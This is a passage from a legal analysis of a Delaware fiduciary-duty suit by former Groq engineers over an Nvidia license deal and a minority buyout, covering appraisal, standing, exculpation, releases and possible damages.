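If the company holds a meeting to vote on the conversion, it must tell shareholders about their appraisal rights at least 20 days beforehand. A shareholder who wants an appraisal must send a written demand before the vote, must not vote in favor, and must keep the shares until the conversion takes effect. If insiders approve the conversion by written consent instead, the company must notify the other shareholders no later than 10 days after it takes effect, and they then have 20 days to send their demands. In either case, someone must file a petition in court within 120 days of the conversion.

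Serebrin and Rubin filed their complaint on October 2, 102 days after Groq announced the June round. If the conversion took effect on June 4 or later, they were within the 120 days allowed for an appraisal petition. But the published accounts don't mention a petition, and one would have failed unless they had already demanded appraisal in writing. Their stock agreements may also have waived their appraisal rights. In Manti Holdings v. Authentix (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that sophisticated shareholders with their own lawyers could waive those rights in advance. A former engineer who had signed a standard employee form might be able to argue that this decision doesn't apply.

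Delaware's method of calculating fair value would favor the plaintiffs. Judges value the whole company as a going concern, meaning a business that will keep operating, and assign each share a proportionate part of that value. In Cavalier Oil v. Harnett (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a company pay less for a small stake merely because it did not give its holder control. If Groq assigned no value to its ongoing business, it used a method that no Delaware judge would accept in an appraisal.

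Fair value excludes gains from the conversion itself but includes the value of plans already under way. In Cede v. Technicolor (1996), a new owner took over a film-processing company and began changing its strategy before buying out the remaining shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that those shareholders were entitled to the value the new strategy had added by the date of the buyout. Groq said in June that its board and lead investors had spent months preparing the cloud strategy. If they had agreed on it before the buyout, the price paid to departing shareholders should have reflected the strategy's prospects on the buyout date.

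### Why sue for breach of duty instead

An appraisal would have been too narrow for this lawsuit. It mainly determines what the company was worth on the day of the conversion, it helps only shareholders who sent a demand on time, and the company pays. A class action for breach of duty can cover every shareholder in the buyout, seek damages from the directors themselves, and include the license and the stock pool.

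Appraisal can also leave shareholders worse off than accepting the deal. Hewlett-Packard bought the networking company Aruba for $24.67 a share in 2015, but investors who demanded an appraisal received only $19.10 a share after the Delaware Supreme Court decided the case in 2019. Groq's former shareholders would face little risk of that if the buyout really paid them almost nothing for the business, but a small shareholder might still not want to pay valuation experts and wait years for the result.

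Rabkin v. Philip A. Hunt Chemical (1985) limits a defense directors often raise, that shareholders who only dislike the price should have asked for an appraisal. Olin had bought a majority of the chemical company Hunt at $25 a share and promised to pay the same price if it acquired the rest within a year. It waited for the year to end and then offered $20. The Delaware Supreme Court let the minority sue because they objected to how Olin had timed and arranged the deal, not only to the price. Serebrin and Rubin similarly complain that the board removed them just before a funding round at a much higher value. Their claim would be strongest if talks about the August round had already begun when Groq set the buyout price.

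Groq's disclosures to shareholders could be almost as important. A shareholder deciding whether to demand an appraisal would want to know that Nvidia might invest and that insiders were preparing to buy more of the company. In Berger v. Pubco (2009), a company left important information out of its notice to the shareholders it was buying out, and the Delaware Supreme Court let them seek the difference between the buyout price and fair value without first demanding an appraisal. Nobody has published Groq's notice.

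### Why the buyout may face stricter review

Entire fairness review is more likely for the buyout than for the license. In the license deal, Nvidia was an outside buyer using its own money, and shareholders still owned Groq afterward. The buyout ended the minority shareholders' ownership, and the affiliated funds gained from a low price even if they weren't formally the buyers. Any director who represented one of these funds would therefore have had a direct conflict.

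Vice Chancellor Will recently considered broadly similar claims in Shafi v. Chien (Reynolds, 2025). The founders of the social media startup Get Together accused three venture capital firms, which held three of the six board seats, of pulling out too quickly and emptying the company's $40 million cash reserve. Will let most of the claims continue, including those over the three directors' loyalty. Unlike Groq, Get Together collapsed, but both cases concern fund representatives who allegedly used their board seats to benefit their funds.

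The requirements are stricter still if the funds controlled Groq together. Under the 2025 version of Section 144, a controlling shareholder who buys out everyone else is protected only if the deal is shown to be fair or if both an independent committee and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approve it. For most other deals with a controlling shareholder, either the committee's approval or the vote is enough. The buyout rule covers private companies and expressly includes conversions.

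The plaintiffs would need to show that the funds were acting together and had enough power. Under the statute, a group needs a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or at least a third of the votes combined with equivalent power over the company's management. The promise by Disruptive and Infinitum to guarantee the June round shows that they cooperated on financing, but not that they agreed on a buyout price or that BlackRock and Social Capital were involved. The funds' combined voting power isn't public.

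Even the strictest review wouldn't guarantee a win for the plaintiffs. In *Jacobs v. Akademos, Inc.* (2024), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a company that ran online bookstores for colleges had forced out its small shareholders. Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that the plaintiffs had the "shorter, tighter story", with a forced buyout, embarrassing internal documents and a price they called too low. The defendants still won at trial because they proved the price was fair. Akademos had never had a profitable year in more than two decades, and Laster did not share its founder's optimism about its future. Groq's defendants would have to make a similar argument about a business in which their chairman's firm was investing at a $3.5 billion valuation.

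## Obstacles to the suit and the remedies it seeks

The buyout is probably the plaintiffs' strongest complaint, but it may also have ended their right to pursue some of the others, because people who no longer own part of a company usually can't sue on its behalf. The defendants could also rely on a protective clause in Groq's charter, on releases that shareholders may have signed, or on a lack of facts about individual directors. As of early December 2026, no press account had described a filing by the defendants, so it isn't known which of these defenses they will raise.

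### Whether the plaintiffs still own a stake

Serebrin and Rubin are probably former shareholders, as Rutz describes them, although Globes and 金融界 report that they still hold Groq shares. Groq Inc. is now an LLC, so nobody can still hold shares in it. The plaintiffs could only hold units in Groq LLC, and no account mentions any. The reports of current ownership most likely refer to the shares the two held when the board signed the Nvidia deal.

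The suit includes derivative claims, which normally require a current stake in the company, so the engineers may still hold shares. But lawyers often bring both direct and derivative claims so that they still have a case if the judge classifies one differently than they hoped. Former shareholders can also try to use exceptions to the stake requirement.

### Which claims belong to shareholders

Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (2004) distinguishes direct from derivative claims by who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. In that case, shareholders of an investment bank sued because its sale to Credit Suisse closed 22 days late, which they said cost them interest. The table applies the test to the Groq allegations, though a judge could classify some of them differently depending on how the plaintiffs worded them.

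| Allegation | Who suffered the harm | Likely type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| No vote before the Nvidia deal | Shareholders, who lost a right to vote | Class |
| License fee too low | Groq, which received the fee | Derivative, unless the deal was a sale of the company |
| Stock pool included payment for the company | Groq, if the money would otherwise have gone into the fee | Derivative, with the same exception |
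| Avoidable tax | Groq, which paid it | Derivative |
| Warrants and cheap financing for the affiliated funds | Groq, which got too little in return | Derivative |
| Buyout price too low | The departing shareholders | Class |

The argument about form and substance also matters here because of the exception for a sale of the company. When a board sells a company too cheaply in a merger, its shareholders can sue directly because they personally receive the low price. If Vice Chancellor Will accepts that the Nvidia deal was effectively such a sale, the plaintiffs can bring their largest claims as a class. If she considers it a license, any underpayment was for Groq's own technology, so the claim belongs to Groq.

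The financing claim is more clearly derivative. Plaintiffs could once treat a sale of underpriced stock to a controlling shareholder as harming both the company and its other owners, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in Brookfield v. Rosson (2021) that such claims are derivative only. Serebrin and Rubin could still use the June funding round as evidence that the buyout price was too low.

Whether a claim is direct or derivative can determine whether investors recover anything. An investor in El Paso Pipeline Partners proved at trial that the partnership had overpaid its parent company by $171 million for assets. By then another company had acquired the partnership. The trial judge still awarded outside investors their share, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2016, holding that the claim was derivative and that the investor had lost it in the acquisition. No damages were paid.

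### Ways around a lost derivative claim

Lewis v. Anderson (1984) is the leading case on how shareholders lose derivative claims. A shareholder of the oil company Conoco sued over generous severance contracts that its board had given executives during a takeover fight. DuPont then acquired Conoco, and the shareholder's stock became DuPont stock. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the claim now belonged to Conoco under its new owner and that the former shareholder could no longer pursue it.

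The court allowed two exceptions. The first covers a fraudulent merger that insiders carried out merely to end derivative suits. It probably won't help the engineers, because Groq had other plausible reasons for its conversion and buyout, such as having fewer owners and attracting new investors. The second covers a reorganization that leaves the shareholder owning the same business in a different form. A conversion to an LLC fits that description well for someone who kept a stake, but not for someone who received cash and left.

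In re Primedia (2013) offers a better route. The investment firm KKR controlled Primedia, a publisher of apartment guides, and shareholders had a derivative claim that KKR had traded Primedia's securities using inside information. The claim was worth up to about $190 million when Primedia was about to be sold to an outside buyer for roughly $316 million. Vice Chancellor Laster let shareholders challenge the sale itself because the price included nothing for the claim. They had to show that the claim was viable and large enough to matter, and that the buyer would neither pursue it nor pay for it.

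Serebrin and Rubin could argue that the buyout price should have included the value of Groq's claims against its own directors. Groq LLC now owns those claims but is unlikely to pursue them, because its chairman, Alex Davis, heads one of the affiliated funds. The claims would also be large enough to support this argument. The alleged $3.5 billion in avoidable tax equals about 26% of the $13.4 billion left of the license fee after federal tax. In Morris v. Spectra Energy Partners (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court let a similar case continue over a claim worth about 3% of the merger price.

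The plaintiffs would have difficulty showing that their claims were viable, especially the tax claim, because directors have wide discretion over taxes unless they are disloyal. The plaintiffs would also recover only the departing shareholders' portion. If those shareholders had owned 20% of Groq, a successful $3.5 billion claim would be worth $700 million to them.

If the plaintiffs do have standing to bring ordinary derivative claims, they must also ask the board to sue or show that at least half of its members couldn't consider the request impartially. Under United Food v. Zuckerberg (2021), judges assess each director's impartiality separately. The relevant board would be the one in charge of Groq LLC when the plaintiffs sued in October 2026. Davis and John Yetimoglu of Infinitum would be easy to challenge, but the board's full membership isn't public.

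### What the charter can excuse

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter protect directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowingly breaking the law, or taking an improper personal benefit. Groq's charter almost certainly has such a clause. If it does, a director who spent too little time on the Nvidia deal would owe nothing, while one who approved it to get warrants for a fund could owe a great deal.

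In re Cornerstone Therapeutics (2015) made these clauses more useful. A majority shareholder had bought out the rest of a drug company, so the judge was reviewing the deal for entire fairness. The independent directors asked to be dismissed from the case because nobody had accused them of anything worse than carelessness. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that plaintiffs need a disloyalty or bad-faith claim against each protected director, however strictly the judge reviews the deal. The Zoox directors relied on the same decision, according to the Delaware court's opinion, but the case continued against six of the eight.

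Officers have less protection than directors. Since August 2022, a charter has also been able to shield certain senior officers from liability for carelessness, but only in direct claims. The company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can still recover from them. Groq would normally have rewritten its charter for its 2024 and 2025 funding rounds and could have added the newer clause then. Even if it did, Madra could be liable to Groq for careless negotiation. Ross was both a director and chief executive, and directors' wider protection wouldn't cover what he did as chief executive.

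### Facts about each director

*David Rostov v. Alcon Research, LLC*, the Delaware Court of Chancery's June 2026 ruling on a biotech company's abandoned public offering, shows how a case can fail before anyone gives evidence. Rostov was a co-founder and former finance chief of Aurion Biotech, which was developing a cell therapy for the eye. Alcon, one of Aurion's investors, opposed the offering because it would have ended Alcon's special rights. After an independent committee voted to postpone the offering, Alcon bought enough shares to take control. Alcon and another investor then replaced a director and dissolved every board committee, according to the ruling.

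Chancellor McCormick dismissed all six counts of the suit, partly because Rostov had accused the directors as a group. According to Reed Smith, McCormick wrote that a plaintiff can't rebut the presumption that directors acted in good faith by using a plural pronoun without supporting facts.

Published accounts of the Groq complaint mostly refer to "the board" rather than to individual directors, though the complaint itself may be more specific. It does allege that Ross discussed a job with Nvidia while negotiating the deal. A claim against Youngme Moon or Andy Rappaport, if they were still directors, would need similar detail, such as an email showing that they knew about the job talks and deliberately ignored them. Approving the deal without a fairness opinion would not be enough.

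Timing also hurt Rostov's case, because the committee had postponed the offering before Alcon did anything he objected to. It could likewise affect which Groq directors are liable. A director who joined in 2026 can't be liable for approving the license on Christmas Eve, and one who left before the summer probably had no part in setting the buyout price. Ross had gone to Nvidia by then, although it isn't known when he left the board. A&O Shearman notes that McCormick also rejected a claim against a chairman for resigning, because directors are generally free to resign.

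### Releases and time limits

Companies often ask departing shareholders to sign a release of claims before they receive their money. It is not publicly known whether Groq did. In Cigna v. Audax (2014), a shareholder in a health technology company refused to sign a release after a merger. The Court of Chancery held that the release wasn't binding because the merger had already given the shareholder a right to be paid, so the company offered nothing in return for the signature.

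If Groq sent its former shareholders a similar form, they could make the same argument. A release would be harder to challenge if Groq had offered to buy shares and holders had chosen to sell, signing the release in exchange for the price. Any release that Serebrin or Rubin signed when leaving their jobs would be less of an obstacle to the suit, because such releases normally cover only existing claims and the Nvidia deal hadn't happened yet.

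Some startup investors also promise in advance not to challenge a future sale. In New Enterprise Associates v. Rich (2023), venture funds had made that promise and then sued over cheap stock that insiders allegedly bought before the company's sale. Laster held that sophisticated investors can make such promises, but that the promises can't protect directors who intentionally harm those investors. Ordinary employees often don't sign agreements with these terms, and an engineer who did would have a better excuse than a venture fund for not understanding them.

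Even without a release, shareholders can lose their claim by accepting a deal. In Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court held that informed shareholders who vote for a merger or take its benefits can't later attack its fairness. Whether and how Serebrin and Rubin voted in 2026 could therefore matter. This defense would be weak if Groq withheld important facts or took their shares without giving them a choice.

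Time limits should cause little trouble. Judges usually allow three years for claims of this kind, and the plaintiffs sued about nine months after the Nvidia deal closed. The limits could matter if the plaintiffs wait too long to add defendants such as the affiliated funds. A&O Shearman reports that in July 2026 Vice Chancellor Will dismissed a derivative suit over the drug company Axsome, rejecting the argument that a shareholder's request for company records necessarily pauses the time limit.

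### Damages and who would pay them

The National Law Review lists five remedies: damages, the return of insiders' gains, rescission or its equivalent in money, a constructive trust, and a ruling that the defendants must prove the deal was entirely fair. That ruling wouldn't award any money by itself, but it would help the plaintiffs in settlement talks by making the case much harder to dismiss early and more expensive for the defendants to lose.

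Damages for the buyout would normally be the shares' fair value on the buyout date minus the price Groq paid. Damages for the license would be based on what shareholders would have received from a properly negotiated deal. The table shows the most that three of the claims could add for someone who owned 0.01% of Groq and for a class that owned 20%.

| Claim | Holder of 0.01% | Class with 20% |
|---|---|---|
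| Entire stock pool should have gone to shareholders | $300,000 | $600 million |
| All of the corporate tax was avoidable | $357,000 | $714 million |
| Buyout paid nothing for a business worth $2.5 billion | $250,000 | $500 million |
| Total | $907,000 | $1.8 billion |

These figures are before shareholders' own taxes, and every row uses an assumption very favorable to the plaintiffs. The class could have lost several billion dollars only if it owned much more than 20%, or if Nvidia would have paid much more than $20 billion. Interest would add to any award. At 9% a year, $500 million would earn $135 million in simple interest over three years.

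The court can order only the defendants to pay, and the four affiliated funds aren't defendants. Groq LLC isn't an obvious source of damages for disloyalty either, because a company doesn't owe fiduciary duties to its own shareholders. The directors and officers would be personally liable. After Dole Food's chief executive bought out its other shareholders in 2013, for example, Laster held him and Dole's president liable for about $148 million because they had misled the independent committee and driven down the price.

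Few people could pay a $1.8 billion judgment, and insurance for a startup's directors usually covers far less. Groq LLC may reimburse directors who acted in good faith, but for a derivative judgment, Delaware law generally limits reimbursement to their legal costs. Funds also commonly agree to cover employees who sit on boards for them, so BlackRock or Social Capital could pay part of a settlement without being sued.

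Nvidia could pay damages, but it would be difficult to hold liable. A buyer is liable for helping directors breach their duties only if it does so knowingly. The M&A Lawyer (2025) describes the Delaware Supreme Court's decision that TC Energy wasn't liable for breaches by the executives who sold it Columbia Pipeline, because the company had no actual knowledge of their misconduct. Nvidia knew it was offering Ross a job, but the plaintiffs would have to show that it also knew both that Ross was breaching a duty to Groq and that its own part in the breach was improper.

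### Taking back the insiders' gains

A court can make disloyal directors give up their profits even if shareholders lost nothing. In Thorpe v. CERBCO (1996), two brothers who controlled a holding company diverted a buyer's interest from the company's main subsidiary to their own shares. The Delaware Supreme Court found them disloyal but noted that they could legally have voted down a sale of the subsidiary under Section 271. Other shareholders therefore couldn't recover the profit from a sale that would never have happened. The brothers still had to give up $75,000 that the buyer had paid them during the negotiations.

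Both sides could use that reasoning. If Groq's insiders had enough votes to approve the Nvidia deal, the defendants can argue that the missing vote caused no loss. The plaintiffs can answer that Ross still isn't entitled to keep anything he gained through disloyalty. But they would have to separate those gains from fair pay for his work at Nvidia, which could be difficult for stock that vests over several years.

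A constructive trust would let the court treat particular property as belonging to the people who should have received it. It could apply to identifiable Nvidia shares, warrants or units in Groq LLC. If a director wrongly received shares worth $10 million that are now worth $15 million, the shareholders would get the shares, including the $5 million increase. A court would probably need the affiliated funds in the case before it took their warrants, so leaving them out weakens this remedy.

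If the deal qualified for protection under the amended Section 144, the plaintiffs would lose these remedies too. The protection bars equitable relief, including rescission and constructive trusts, according to Willkie's *2025 Delaware Year End Review MA and Stockholder Litigation* (2026).

### Why the license is hard to undo

Rescission means cancelling a deal and returning everyone to where they started. That would be close to impossible for the license. Nvidia already makes racks based on Groq's technology, Groq would have to repay money it has already sent to shareholders and the tax authorities, and no judge would order the engineers to return to their old jobs. Nvidia would also have to be a party to the suit before a court could cancel its contract.

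The buyout would be easier to reverse. Groq LLC could give former shareholders units, and they could return the cash they received for their shares. But the August investors bought in after the buyout, and the new units would leave them with a smaller percentage than they paid for. A judge might avoid that by making the funds that gained from the buyout give up some of their units, but only if those funds were defendants.

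Rescissory damages are the money equivalent of undoing the deal. They are based on what the property is worth at the time of judgment, so shareholders benefit from any increase since they lost it. Suppose a stake in the cloud business was worth $100 at the buyout, Groq paid $20 for it, and it is worth $250 when the judge decides. Ordinary damages would be $80, and rescissory damages would be $230. In Lynch v. Vickers Energy (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court approved this measure for shareholders who had sold to a majority owner on misleading information. Judges mostly reserve rescissory damages for serious disloyalty. They would also be lower than ordinary damages if the value of AI companies fell sharply before the judgment.

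### The stages ahead

The defendants will probably move to dismiss. Under the Court of Chancery's rules, the plaintiffs can then amend their complaint or defend it. If they defend it and lose, they usually don't get another chance to amend. For class claims, they need only allege facts that make a right to relief reasonably conceivable, but derivative claims require more specific facts explaining why they didn't ask the board to sue.

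A mixed ruling is quite likely, with the buyout claim surviving more easily than the tax claim. Judges often dismiss part of a startup case and keep the rest. The Delaware Court of Chancery did so at the motion-to-dismiss stage in a case that early friends-and-family investors brought over a "cram-down" financing, which sharply reduces existing owners' stakes.

This stage can be slow. McCormick (2025) ruled in June 2025 on the Zoox case, *James Wei v. Jesse Levinson*, which was filed in 2023. According to Reynolds, Will ruled in March 2025 on the Get Together suit, also filed in 2023. But Will dismissed the 2025 Axsome suit within about a year. At a similar pace, a decision on the Groq motion would come in 2027 or 2028.

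If any claim survives, both sides will exchange documents and question witnesses under oath in discovery. The plaintiffs would want the license and the release, board minutes, draft offers from Nvidia, messages showing when the job talks started, the shareholder list, and any analysis comparing a license with a share purchase. For the buyout, the most useful documents would be the valuation Groq used, its notice to shareholders, and its pitch to investors for the June round. Startups regularly commission outside valuations of their common stock to set option prices, so Groq should have some from before the deal.

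The plaintiffs could subpoena documents from Nvidia even though it isn't a defendant. Legal advice normally stays confidential, but directors who say in their defense that they followed it may have to disclose it.

Before a trial, Will would also have to decide whether Serebrin and Rubin can represent the other shareholders. The loser at trial could appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. The parties could settle at any point, but a class settlement needs the court's approval because it would also end the claims of shareholders who never took part. A&O Shearman describes a different outcome in an earlier Aurion suit, in which the shareholder who sued settled after Alcon bought its stock. The judge approved that settlement over several objections but left other shareholders free to sue.
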